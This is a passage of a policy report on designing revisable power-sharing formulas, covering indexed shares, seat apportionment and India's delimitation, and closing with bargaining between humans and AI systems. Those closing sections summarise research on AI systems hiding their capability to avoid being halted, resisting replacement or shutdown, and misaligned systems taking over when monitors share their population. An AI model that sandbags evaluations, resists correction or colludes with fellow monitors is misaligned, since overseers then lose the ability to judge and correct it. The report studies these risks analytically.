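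The losing party has to sign the agreement, so it is hard to stop it from blocking changes by taking away its veto. If Hill knows that it will be weaker at the first review, a clause that lets Coast raise its share then only sets a date for Hill to lose some of its own. A fixed formula reassured Hill because it ruled this out. South Africa's principles suggest a compromise, in which the parties limit in advance what a review can change. For numerical shares, they could cap the change at any one review.

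### Many small shifts instead of one large one

The best argument for regular review is that it breaks a large shift into many small ones. No party then faces a sudden loss at any single review, and the rising party never has to wait long for an improvement. Fearon's finding that small concessions need not lead to war supports this.

The steps can be small. Suppose Coast starts as strong as Hill, and its strength relative to Hill grows by a third each year. If each yearly review moved four percentage points of the revenue from Hill to Coast, Coast would prefer its share to a fight throughout the next ten years, even though by the end it would be about 18 times as strong as Hill.

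Hill's position is much worse. Its share would fall from 50 to 10 per cent over the decade, while fighting at the start would be worth 40 per cent a year to it. It would prefer waiting to fighting only if it valued each year at no more than about 72 per cent of the one before, which is very impatient for a government. Dividing the loss into ten parts does not reduce the total, and a party that looks far enough ahead will respond to the total. Krainin's result on slow shifts implies the same.

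Regular review is more useful when the shift is likely to level off. If Coast's chance of winning settled at 0.7, a 56 per cent share would be enough to keep it from fighting. Hill would keep 44 per cent, more than the 40 per cent it could get by fighting at the start, so it would have no reason to attack either. An equal split that nobody could revise or enforce would have failed once Coast's chance passed 0.625. If the parties are patient and a fight would destroy a fifth of the revenue, review can prevent a fight where Coast's chance settles between 0.625 and 0.75. Above 0.75, Hill would need some protection that a review could not take away.

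## Indexed shares

An indexed share changes without a new negotiation, which one side could stall. The parties agree on a measured quantity and a formula when they sign, and anyone with the data can then calculate the new shares. A party whose share is shrinking can no longer gain by stalling, but it can dispute the data, and with enough allies it can suspend the formula.

### From a measurement to a share

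Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, adjusted its members' shares by formula for nearly three decades. The members signed its agreements on 20 August 1971, and the agreements took effect in February 1973, according to the copy in *Decreto 1472 de 2002* (2002), a Colombian decree. Each member's investment share determined how much capital the member had to contribute and, for the larger members, how many votes it cast.

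The parties to such an agreement have to choose a measure and then verify it. Intelsat's members chose use, so a country that accounted for 10 per cent of all use of the satellites held 10 per cent of the investment. Verification was easy because Intelsat billed its members for use and had the figures in its own accounts. A member that exaggerated its use would have had to pay for the excess.

Most measurements also need smoothing, so that one unusual month does not change the shares. Intelsat averaged each member's charges over the six months before a recalculation. A longer average is steadier but more out of date. A three-year average describes the position about 18 months ago. If one party gains on the other by 1.4 per cent a year, as in Lebanon, their relative strength has changed by only 2 per cent since then. If it gains by a third each year, the change is 54 per cent. If relative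 strength doubles every year, the leader's advantage is 2.8 times what the average shows.

The parties must then convert the smoothed figure into a share, which Intelsat did simply by taking a percentage. They can also set floors and ceilings. No Intelsat member could hold less than 0.05 per cent, and no governor on its board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The board distributed any excess equally among the other governors.

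Comsat, the American member of Intelsat, held 61 per cent under the interim arrangements of 1964 and only about a fifth by the late 1990s. The decline caused no crisis, partly because a smaller share required less capital. The United States had also begun to license private competitors in the 1980s, so it depended less on Intelsat. The members privatised the organisation in 2001. Forethought's plan for an international AGI project gives the United States a fixed 52 per cent instead of copying Intelsat's formula.

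### Turning percentages into whole seats

Unlike money and votes, seats cannot be divided into fractions to match an index exactly. Suppose a council has ten seats and the index gives party A 45.5 per cent, party B 35.5 per cent and party C 19 per cent. The parties are then entitled to 4.55, 3.55 and 1.9 seats. Rounding each to the nearest whole number gives them 5, 4 and 2 seats, for a total of eleven, which is one more than the council has.

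The American senator Daniel Webster proposed a solution in 1832. Under the Webster method, officials divide every party's figure by the same number, round the results to the nearest whole number, and adjust the divisor until the total is right. Here a divisor of 10.12 works:

| Party | Index | Divided by 10 | Rounded | Divided by 10.12 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45.5% | 4.55 | 5 | 4.50 (just under) | 4 |
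| B | 35.5% | 3.55 | 4 | 3.51 | 4 |
| C | 19.0% | 1.90 | 2 | 1.88 | 2 |
| Total | 100% | 10 | 11 | 9.88 | 10 |

A and B now have four seats each, although A is ten points larger. If A gains a fifth of a percentage point from B, the same divisor gives A five seats and B three. A can then block any proposal that needs a majority, even though the change in its share is smaller than the error in most measurements. The parties would therefore have good reason to fight over the data. A larger council would reduce the problem, and letting each delegate cast a vote equal to the party's exact percentage would remove it.

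Under the method that Congress used in the nineteenth century, a state could lose a seat merely because the House had grown. Each state got the whole number of seats it was entitled to, and the leftover seats went to the states with the largest fractions. After the 1880 census, a government clerk found that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 members but only seven in a House of 300. Under the Webster method, a larger total cannot by itself take a seat from a state.

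Guaranteed minimums complicate the rounding further. Surya and Sriram (2026), in *Issues for Consideration*, projected how many seats each Indian state would have in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, based on the 2011 census. Their figures add up to 548 for a house of 543. They attribute the difference to rounding, but the minimums guaranteed to small states seem to explain it better, since they add six seats and rounding alone would have left the total one short. Applied to the same populations, the Webster method reaches 543 with a divisor of about 2,272,000 people. To accommodate the minimums, five large states would each get one seat fewer than in the projection: Uttar Pradesh, Maharashtra, West Bengal, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh (counted together with Telangana).

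### The EU Council and the US House

In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, each government used to have a fixed number of votes. Under the Treaty of Nice, Germany had 29 votes for 82 million people, while Poland had 27 for 38 million. The Treaty of Lisbon replaced these weights, and most proposals now need the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, together containing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

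Poland and Spain blocked an early version of this rule in 2003 because they would have lost influence relative to the largest countries. In 2007 Poland proposed weights based on the square root of population, which would have narrowed Germany's lead. Poland accepted the new rule in return for a delay. The rule took effect in November 2014, and until the end of March 2017 any government could ask for a vote under the old weights.

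The Council has updated the population figures every year since. When the United Kingdom left in 2020, every remaining country's share of the population rose without any negotiation over voting weights. The first test counts each state equally, which gives small countries some protection. But the governments that stood to lose got about a decade's notice, which would be far too long where relative strength can double in a year.

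The US Constitution requires a census every ten years and a division of seats in the House of Representatives by population, but it has no provision for Congress failing to act. Congress did not reallocate the seats after the 1920 census, which showed for the first time that most Americans lived in towns and cities. Members from rural states that were about to lose seats questioned the count and argued over the method of rounding. The shares from the 1910 census stayed in use until the 1932 election, when 27 of the 435 seats had to move at once, nine of them to California.

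In 1929 Congress changed the default so that new shares take effect after each census unless it passes a different law. Congress has not missed a reapportionment since, but it has still argued over the details. In 1941 it replaced the Webster method with one that favors small states slightly more, which moved one seat from Michigan to Arkansas. The Democrats controlled Congress and expected to win the Arkansas seat.

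### India's frozen seats

India's constitution also calls for a new division of seats after every census, and parliament followed it until 1971. In 1976 Indira Gandhi's government froze each state's share of the Lok Sabha at its 1971 level. Family planning was national policy, and indexing seats to population would have taken them from the states that had done most to lower their birth rates. Patel (2026) notes in *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different* that the next government repealed much of the amendment that contained the freeze but kept the freeze. In 2001 parliament extended it until the first census after 2026.

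The population of Bihar, in the north, has grown by about 215 per cent since 1971, and that of Kerala, in the south, by 70 per cent. In *Delimitation After Defeat*, Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina (2026) calculate how many seats would have to move between states to restore proportional shares. They estimate 26 seats from the 2011 census and 36 from projections for 2026, compared with an earlier estimate of 19 from the 2001 census. Bihar, Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan would gain 26 of those 36 seats.

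In April 2026 the government tried to enlarge the Lok Sabha and redraw constituencies using the 2011 census. Ministers said that every state would keep its share, but the bill did not guarantee this, and it fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed. In December they brought a new bill that gives every state 50 per cent more seats and keeps the 1971 shares until 2051. The lower house passed it by 363 votes to 166, and the upper house passed it on 3 December by 177 to 65, according to Outlook India's *Delimitation Bill Passes Rajya Sabha 177-65* (2026). At least half the state legislatures must now ratify it.

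Tamil Nadu, Kerala, Karnataka, Telangana and Punjab had demanded the extra 25 years, as The News Minute's *Explained* reported before the April vote. Eastern Eye's *Modi government wins approval for major parliamentary expansion* notes that several parties switched sides between April and December. The DMK, a party from Tamil Nadu, did so after its leader obtained written commitments to the state's 7.18 per cent share and the 1971 base, according to Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* (2026). Odisha's main regional party agreed to support the bill after the government promised the state 32 seats, which rounds up the 31.5 that Odisha would get from a 50 per cent increase on its current 21.

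Those who would lose seats under an index can suspend it even when the default favours the other side, as happened in India. If parliament had passed nothing, the freeze would have ended with the publication of the next census, and seats would have followed population again. The southern states needed a constitutional amendment to prevent that, and they got one partly because the government needed their parties' votes to bring a quota for women into force before the 2029 election. A uniform increase in seats also meant that no state lost any. Northern voters will be underrepresented, and the mismatch between seats and population will probably keep growing. Hindustan Times' *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance* (2026) describes the result as a further drift away from equal votes.

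It also matters who chooses the data. *Which Census?* (2026) explains that the constitution requires the latest published census and that only an amendment can change this. The April bill would have let parliament choose the census by ordinary law, which a government with a simple majority could pass alone. The calculation can also be very sensitive to population estimates. Tillin and colleagues estimate that the Lok Sabha would need 775 members to become proportional without any state losing seats. A 2019 study put the figure at 848, mainly because it assumed that Kerala would have four million fewer people.

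### Formulas and renegotiation in long contracts

Companies that sign long contracts face a similar choice. A gas supplier and a pipeline company can tie the price to a published figure or agree to renegotiate it every few years. *Pretia ex Machina?* (Crocker and Masten, 1991) distinguishes between price formulas and renegotiation as ways of adjusting a long-term contract. A formula avoids repeated bargaining, but the price it sets can drift away from what the product is worth. If the companies renegotiate, they can take account of anything that has happened since signing, but either side can hold out for better terms.

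*Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people would capture every gain from trade if making and enforcing agreements cost nothing. On this view, neither adjusting terms by formula nor renegotiating them is better in general. The parties should choose whichever wastes less in their circumstances, and should renegotiate more often only if the old terms have become bad enough to justify the expense.

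Evidence from natural gas contracts suggests that badly designed terms make long agreements less attractive. Crocker and Masten (1988), in *Mitigating Contractual Hazards*, studied contracts signed when the US government regulated prices at the well. Buyers could not compete by offering more money, so they competed through other terms, which distorted the contracts. These distortions made long commitments significantly more costly, and the parties signed shorter contracts. An AI agreement with a poor index might likewise not last as long as one with no index.

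Contracts that follow a well-known market price rarely lead to disputes, unless the published price disappears or stops being relevant. For example, European gas contracts tied the price of gas to the price of oil products for decades. After 2008, the market price of gas fell well below the formula price, so buyers turned to the price-review clauses in their contracts, and many of the disputes ended in arbitration. A formula for AI shares would need a similar review clause, because a measure of capability can lose its relevance within a year or two.

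### Indexing only part of a share

In the bargaining model, an index that follows the parties' strength exactly can be as dangerous as one that doesn't follow it at all. The figures below are this report's own calculations, using Powell's payoffs and assuming patient parties.

In a simple example, two groups, Hill and Coast, are equally strong and divide a port's revenue equally. Both know that Coast's chance of winning a fight will rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and that a fight would destroy a fifth of the revenue. After the shift, Coast can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the revenue from a fight, so it will accept no less than that. Hill can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from fighting now, so it will let Coast have at most 0.60. A lasting formula therefore has to give Coast between 0.56 and 0.60 of the revenue.

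Under partial indexing, one part of the share stays fixed and the rest follows the measured quantity. If w is the fixed part, Coast's share at strength p is

0.5w + p(1 − w)

With p at 0.7, the results are:

| Rule | Coast | Hill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | Coast fights after the shift |
| 70% fixed | 0.56 | 0.44 | Peace, with Coast only just satisfied |
| 60% fixed | 0.58 | 0.42 | Peace |
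| 50% fixed | 0.60 | 0.40 | Peace, with Hill only just satisfied |
| Fully indexed | 0.70 | 0.30 | Hill attacks before the shift |

The fully indexed share fails because it gives Coast much more than Coast could get by force. Hill can foresee on the day it signs that it would lose 20 percentage points of the revenue.

The range of workable weights narrows as the expected shift grows:

| Where Coast's strength settles | Least that Coast will accept | Fixed part that keeps the peace |
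|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.48 | Anything from 0 to 100% |
| 0.65 | 0.52 | 33% to 87% |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 50% to 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 60% only |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | None |

A formula with 60 per cent fixed works for every strength up to 0.75, so the parties do not need to know exactly where the shift will end. For any split that starts out equal, the most robust fixed part is (1 + d)/2, where d is the fraction of the revenue that a fight would destroy. If a fight would destroy a tenth of the revenue, the fixed part is 55 per cent and the formula works up to a strength of about 0.61. If it would destroy three tenths, the fixed part is 65 per cent and the formula works up to about 0.93.

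In the main example, no weighting works once Coast's strength passes 0.75. Coast then wants more than 0.60 and Hill will not concede it, so someone outside has to enforce the formula. As an alternative, Chadefaux proposes that Coast limit its own strength so that it never passes 0.75.

If Coast's strength relative to Hill's grows by a third each year, a fixed equal split fails after 21 months, while partial indexing lasts about 46 months, until Coast reaches a strength of 0.75. If relative strength doubles every year, partial indexing extends the lifetime from nine months to 19. Both estimates assume that Hill expects the growth to stop there. Hill might attack earlier if it expected the growth to continue.

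A ceiling can serve the same purpose as a fixed part. If Coast's share equals its strength up to a maximum of 0.60, Hill always keeps at least 0.40, and Coast has enough until its strength passes 0.75. A ceiling is easier to explain to the public than a weighted formula, though a party that reaches it may resent it more.

Some proposals for India are also partial indexes. Tillin and colleagues describe a scheme in which every state would get a fixed number of seats and the rest would follow population. Telangana's chief minister, Revanth Reddy, suggested basing seats partly on population and partly on each state's economic output, according to Hindustan Times' *Southern pushback grows over proposed Lok Sabha seat hike, delimitation exercise* (2026). Both parts of his formula could change over time, and it would help the richer southern states for as long as their economies stayed ahead.

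### Choosing a measure for AI

Benchmark scores, compute and revenue are the obvious candidates for an AI index. Each has a different weakness:

| Measure | Saturation | Manipulation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Severe, since scores cannot pass 100% and old tests become too easy | Developers can train for the test or hold back a model | Good for released models if an independent body keeps the questions private |
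| Compute | None, though newer chips need a conversion rate | Parties can hide chips, rent them or buy them only to be counted | Fairly good for large data centres, poor for rented capacity |
| Revenue | None | Companies can move sales between subsidiaries or trade services with partners | Good where independent auditors check the accounts |

Saturation can make a large gap look small. If shares were indexed to the LiveBench scores of autumn 2026, China would get 49 per cent and the United States 51 per cent. The Artificial Analysis scores from some weeks later would give China 42 per cent and the United States 58 per cent. Negotiators who knew these results would choose the test that favoured their country.

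Even a score with no upper limit is hard to convert into shares. If the leader's model has 161 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and that of a follower six months behind has 153, dividing in proportion to the scores gives the leader 51 per cent. If the parties instead compare the same models by the length of task each model can handle, and this length doubles every four months, the leader gets 74 per cent. A points scale has no natural zero, so the parties have to negotiate how to convert points into shares, which in effect means negotiating the shares themselves.

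Compute converts much more easily, because a party with twice as many chips of the same kind has twice as much compute. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity that a data centre uses. But compute is only a rough guide to strength, since Grok 3 had a far larger training run than DeepSeek-R1 and did not surpass it. An index of owned chips would also have missed the capacity that Chinese companies rented elsewhere in Asia and then lost.

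Revenue is a sensible basis for sharing benefits, because a company with more income can afford to pay more, but a poor basis for allocating seats. A developer that gives away its models may have great influence and little income, and a government laboratory may have no sales at all.

If more compute brings more votes, a party will declare every chip it has and have reason to exaggerate, but if it brings a larger bill, the party will want to hide some. To limit exaggeration, the agreement can refuse to count chips that inspectors have not seen. Intelsat gave members with larger shares more votes and also required them to pay more. An AI agreement could do the same, which would make false declarations less attractive in either direction.

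### How an index can reward racing

Tying a party's share to its capability gives it another reason to race. India froze the number of seats held by each state because of a similar worry about rewarding population growth. Parents do not have children to win seats for their state, so the effect on births would probably have been small. AI developers would respond much more strongly because they decide directly how much to spend on capability.

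A standard model of contests, introduced by the economist Gordon Tullock, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose two equal developers divide benefits worth 100 a year in proportion to what each spends on capability. Each does best by spending 25. Each then gets half the benefits, the same as if neither had spent anything, but together they have spent 50. If only 40 per cent of the share depends on capability, as in the most robust formula above, each spends 10 and together they spend 20.

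That is as much as a fight would destroy in the Hill and Coast example, so an index could prevent a fight and still lead to the same amount of waste. The calculation overstates the waste, because spending on AI produces useful systems as well as a larger share. However, it leaves out the danger that racing developers will spend less time on safety.

Poland's square-root proposal suggests one way to weaken the incentive. In Tullock's model, dividing the benefits in proportion to the square root of spending halves what each developer spends. It also comes close to solving Hill's problem. When Coast's strength is 0.7, Coast would get 60.4 per cent, just above the 60 that Hill would accept. A ceiling removes the reward for developers that have reached it, but two evenly matched developers would still race towards it.

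The parties could also base shares on something that has little to do with capability, such as population, equality between countries or contributions to a common fund. Any of these would give developers less reason to race. To reward transparency, a party's share could also rise with the proportion of its compute that it opens to inspection. But none of these measures would follow the balance of power, so a party whose capability grew quickly could still end up with a share it would rather fight than accept.

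When a formula sets absolute amounts, the parties can tie those amounts to an overall total and keep each party's share of it fixed. If the American diffusion rule had capped each country at 1 per cent of the world's AI compute instead of 50,000 chips, the allowances would have grown with the industry. No single buyer has much influence over the world total, so the change would have done little to encourage a race.

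## What changes when AI systems are parties

The parties to every agreement described so far are communities, governments or companies, even when they divide AI seats or compute. A government that lets a model draft its delegate's speeches still holds the seat. An AI system would be a party only if it held a share of its own, such as votes it could cast or compute it could use for its own goals. That case is still hypothetical. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them, and that a contract between a person and an AI system is unenforceable at best.

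### Promises built into a model

AI systems can affect a formula without being parties to it, because governments might use them to make promises more believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if rivals feared that it would soon have AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. Those rivals would have a reason to act before that happened, so the United States would benefit from convincing them that it would hold back.

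A promise of restraint by the United States is hard to make credible, because a penalty that deters it today might seem trivial once it had overwhelming power, and the leaders who make the promise may change their minds or leave office. Spending money to show good faith doesn't help much, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would spend the money too.

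One of Patell and Guest's proposals is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. In the most ambitious version, every American model would refuse to help destroy another state.

Patell and Guest acknowledge the technical limits. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. Rivals would have to check the models they knew about and satisfy themselves that there were no secret ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of compute across the United States. A model that refused to design weapons could still contribute to research that made new weapons possible.

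They think restraint could still help if rivals are unsure whether such dominance is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. This fits the bargaining model, since doubt lowers the loss rivals expect. But a specification that the government can rewrite is weak evidence of what the government will do after the shift.

### A shared AI that changes its own weights

Two parties could also own an AI system jointly and have it act for both. They would need to decide how much weight it gives to each owner's interests, such as a fixed half each. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that fixed weights can be inefficient if the owners disagree about how the world works, meaning that another policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, with each owner judging by their own beliefs.

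An efficient system has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the system then observes. The owners are in effect betting on their predictions, and the one who predicts better gains influence over what the system tries to achieve.

Suppose Hill and Coast ask a shared AI to divide a fund of fixed size after two years. Coast thinks traffic at their port has an 80 per cent chance of rising in any year, and Hill thinks the chance is 40 per cent. Their weights start equal. If traffic rises in the first year, the AI multiplies Coast's weight by 0.8 and Hill's by 0.4, so Coast has two thirds of the total. After a second rise, Coast has four fifths.

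As in an example of Critch's about a cake, let each province value the whole fund at 30, half of it at 20 and nothing at 0. The AI then gives everything to one province once that province's weight passes two thirds:

| Port traffic | Coast's weight | Hill's weight | Division of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in both years | 80% | 20% | All to Coast |
| Rises in one year | 40% | 60% | Half each |
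| Rises in neither year | 10% | 90% | All to Hill |

Both provinces would sign this agreement. By their own forecasts, Coast expects a value of 25.6 and Hill expects 20.4, while a guaranteed equal split is worth 20 to each.

But Hill also thought there was a 16 per cent chance that traffic would rise twice, which would leave it with nothing. If that happened, the two sides would still be equally strong, as they were at signing. A fight would lose a fifth of the fund, so Hill could expect 40 per cent of the fund from fighting and would rather fight than accept nothing. The shares would be outside the tolerable range even though the balance of power hadn't changed.

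Critch assumes that both owners know the system's policy and each other's beliefs, so the leaders who signed the agreement should not be surprised by the outcome. Their successors might be surprised to find that the system had stopped serving their province because of a forecast they never made. A guaranteed minimum for each side would give up some of the expected gain but make the agreement easier to accept.

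Critch also warns that an efficient agreement is not necessarily acceptable, since a system that served one owner and ignored the other would be efficient too. The owners may misreport their beliefs to get better terms. If they hold the same beliefs, the weights never change.

### Why humans might halt a change that would help both sides

In Critch's model the machine has no interests of its own. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the human and AI populations as two parties that divide one unit of resources. Mohseni infers an AI system's goals from what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states.

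Humans have two kinds of leverage in this model. The AI may depend on their labour, institutions and infrastructure, and they may be able to damage it if bargaining fails. Let θ (theta) be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without human cooperation, and γ (gamma) the loss that humans could inflict, as a fraction of the AI's full output. Let h be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI, and assume that this share is also enough to keep them supplying what the AI needs. An AI that doesn't care about humans will agree to leave them better off than before only if

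h < 1 − θ + γ

If humans need a quarter of the resources and can do no damage, such an agreement is possible until the AI can produce three quarters of its output alone. If humans can destroy a tenth of the AI's output, the limit rises to 85 per cent. Even when such an agreement is possible, an AI with enough bargaining power might still push humans below their old position, because bargaining guarantees a party only what it would have if the talks failed.

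Mohseni then adds a second period, in which the AI is more capable and needs humans less. Humans can halt this change beforehand and keep the existing terms. In an invented example, humans and today's AI produce 100 units a year, and humans get 40. The next generation would produce 300 but could insist on leaving humans only 30. Humans would therefore halt the change, even though both sides would be better off if it went ahead and humans got 60 and the AI 240.

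This is the commitment problem, with humans as the declining party. If the AI could bind itself now to leave humans a fifth of the later output, humans would have no reason to halt. Mohseni proves that a commitment to later shares removes all inefficient halting, and argues that it is most likely to work if the parties make it while humans still have leverage. South Africa's minority parties did something similar when they secured binding principles before the first democratic election. The terms will reflect bargaining power when they are written, and the enforcers may later face a party that can outthink them. In a formula for AI, the guaranteed human share would correspond to the fixed portion in partial indexing.

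Modest care for humans does not necessarily solve the problem. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, moderately aligned systems face more inefficient halting than systems with no alignment. The moderately aligned systems give humans a better deal in the first period, so humans have more to lose by letting the transition go ahead. The halting disappears only when alignment is close to perfect.

These results depend on assumptions that Mohseni states but does not prove. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need humans less and bargain harder, humans will be able to damage it less relative to its output, and a breakdown will harm humans more. The first assumption would fail if new kinds of work kept AI dependent on people, which could happen. His claim that near-perfect alignment will be necessary also assumes that AI goals are insatiable, so that more capable systems always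 have a use for more resources.

Treating humans as one party also hides differences in their bargaining power. Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until none gains from the deal. A small group that controlled the chips could stay well off long after everyone else had lost their bargaining power. If AI remains a tool, the second party in the model is the people who control it.

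### Concealed capability

Humans can halt a dangerous transition only if they know that it is coming. Mohseni considers a case in which they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such systems are fairly rare. An evaluation has a probability η (eta) of detecting a system that hides its ability. If V is what the system gains by continuing, it does better to hide whenever the cost of hiding is below

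(1 − η)V

If the system gains 100 from continuing and loses 10 by hiding its capability, it will hide unless evaluators catch concealment at least 90 per cent of the time. Below that rate, every highly capable system hides, whatever its goals, so evaluators can't infer capability from a low score or bad intentions from concealment. The rarity of highly capable systems matters because, if they were common, humans might halt everything regardless of the scores. Hiding capability is already technically possible. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers made language models underperform on capability tests.

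Indexing shares to capability has a serious problem, because an AI party has reason to keep its score just below the level that would trigger a halt, even if a higher score would bring it more seats. Its official share would look right while the gap between that share and its actual capability grew. Humans would then misjudge their opponent's strength as well as doubt its promises.

An index based on compute would be less affected by this, though it has other weaknesses. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone. An agreement could also protect part of a system's share if the system reveals its full ability, so that it loses less by being honest.

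### Trade instead of guaranteed shares

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think humans can offer an AI system something better than a guarantee. They argue that under present law, a company whose system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and a capable system will have reason to resist. A promise not to switch the system off would help the system only by making its owner worse off, so humans would be tempted to withdraw the promise later. They make a similar point about political rights that mainly redistribute public money. A reserved block of seats would probably have the same weakness.

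They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans might, for example, trade compute for a cancer cure, and both sides would gain. In a schematic model, a side that suddenly and permanently defeats the other gets 10, while each round of honest trade is worth 4 to each side. Three rounds of trade bring each side 12, but two bring only 8, so trade is better than attack only if both sides expect the relationship to last.

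Even then, trade isn't guaranteed, because if one side expects an attack, its best response is to attack too. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak enough for humans to exploit, because giving up that advantage would show that humans meant to cooperate. They would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on systems improving themselves without human oversight.

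Mohseni replies that trade protects humans only while the AI gains enough from it. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI better than humans at every task could profit by leaving less valuable work to them. That may be true, but humans' contribution must also be worth more than the share they need. The disagreement is partly because Salib and Goldstein compare trade with war, while Mohseni compares it with life before AI. A peaceful deal could still leave humans poorer than they were before AI. Mohseni has the stronger case about the longer term, and Salib and Goldstein accept that trade doesn't protect humans from an AI with nothing to gain from it.

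Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is more pessimistic about bargaining between humans and AI. He applies the bargaining model assuming that AI systems have roughly human-level power. Humans and AI have never fought a war, so neither side can use past wars between them to judge its chances of winning. AI capabilities may also jump too suddenly for gradual concessions to keep up.

Some of the things the two sides would bargain over are themselves sources of power. An AI system would gain power by winning the right to improve itself and lose power by accepting an off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, but Fearon's result on small concessions suggests that limited, gradual permissions might work. The off-switch may be divisible too, since Salib and Goldstein note that a switch with only some chance of working would still reduce what an AI could expect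 to gain from conflict.

Goldstein also argues that wars stay limited when both sides recognise the same natural stopping points, such as a border or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians. Negotiators dividing shares between humans and AI systems would similarly lack an obvious point of agreement. Lebanon's communities could settle on parity because they can plausibly be equals, but it is much less clear what equality would mean between a nation and a model.

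His remedies include better measurement, limits on the growth of capability, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions or even a territory of their own. Giving AI systems such a place or territory would reduce one cause of conflict by creating new shares, but those shares could also be disputed.

### Copies and successors

A formula based on population assumes that a group cannot quickly add members. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce, because copying software is so easy that AI systems could soon outnumber humans by orders of magnitude. If a council divided its seats by headcount between a million people and 1,000 running copies of a model, the copies would get about 0.1 per cent of the seats. If the number of copies then doubled ten times while the number of people stayed the same, the copies would get just over half.

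The council could count each model once, however many copies are running. But a developer could then make slightly different versions and claim a seat for each, so the parties would have to define what counts as a separate model. Mohseni also notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, so several versions might vote together. Counting the chips that run the models would keep developers from gaining seats by making more copies or versions, since copying a model doesn't create more compute.

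Succession is harder to deal with. Human leaders who resent an agreement their predecessors signed still govern the same community. A new AI model may have different goals from the one it replaces, and developers release new models every few months. Mohseni's result on commitment assumes that the AI's alignment stays the same in both periods. If a different system takes over, it may not keep the first system's promises.

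Someone would have to inherit the retired model's share. If the developer chooses the successor, the developer effectively holds the share. Patell and Guest discuss an alternative in which each model helps build the next only if the next will keep the same guarantees. They warn that this would be extremely difficult because small failures could enter at any generation. They also warn that it would be dangerous because it would make AI systems' goals harder to correct. The same technique could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

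The mix of systems holding a share can change even without a formal successor. In another of Mohseni's results, systems that keep more resources for themselves multiply faster. If aligned systems leave humans 20 per cent of their resources, and a monitor that catches a misaligned system removes half of its resources, misaligned systems spread unless monitors catch at least 40 per cent of them. When the monitors are AI systems from the same population, there is also a tipping point. If they would catch 80 per cent of misaligned systems when all the monitors were aligned, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than half of the population. Monitors should therefore come from outside the group they watch.

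### Negotiating at machine speed

AI negotiators could agree on a formula before it went out of date. If a party started with 50 per cent of total strength and its strength relative to the other parties doubled every year, its share would rise to only about 50.05 per cent in a day. Daily reviews could therefore keep each concession tiny.

But for the yearly risk of a breakdown to stay below 1 per cent, the risk at each of the 365 reviews could be no more than about one in 36,000. Goldstein adds that fast decisions by AI systems could force humans to decide quickly too, and that people make more mistakes when they hurry.

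Humans would also have to approve the results, and faster drafting would not have made the US Congress approve changes to the IMF's quotas any sooner. The parties could approve limits in advance and let AI negotiators adjust the shares within them, with a clear default outcome if the negotiators failed to agree. But daily adjustments would not reduce a declining party's total loss.
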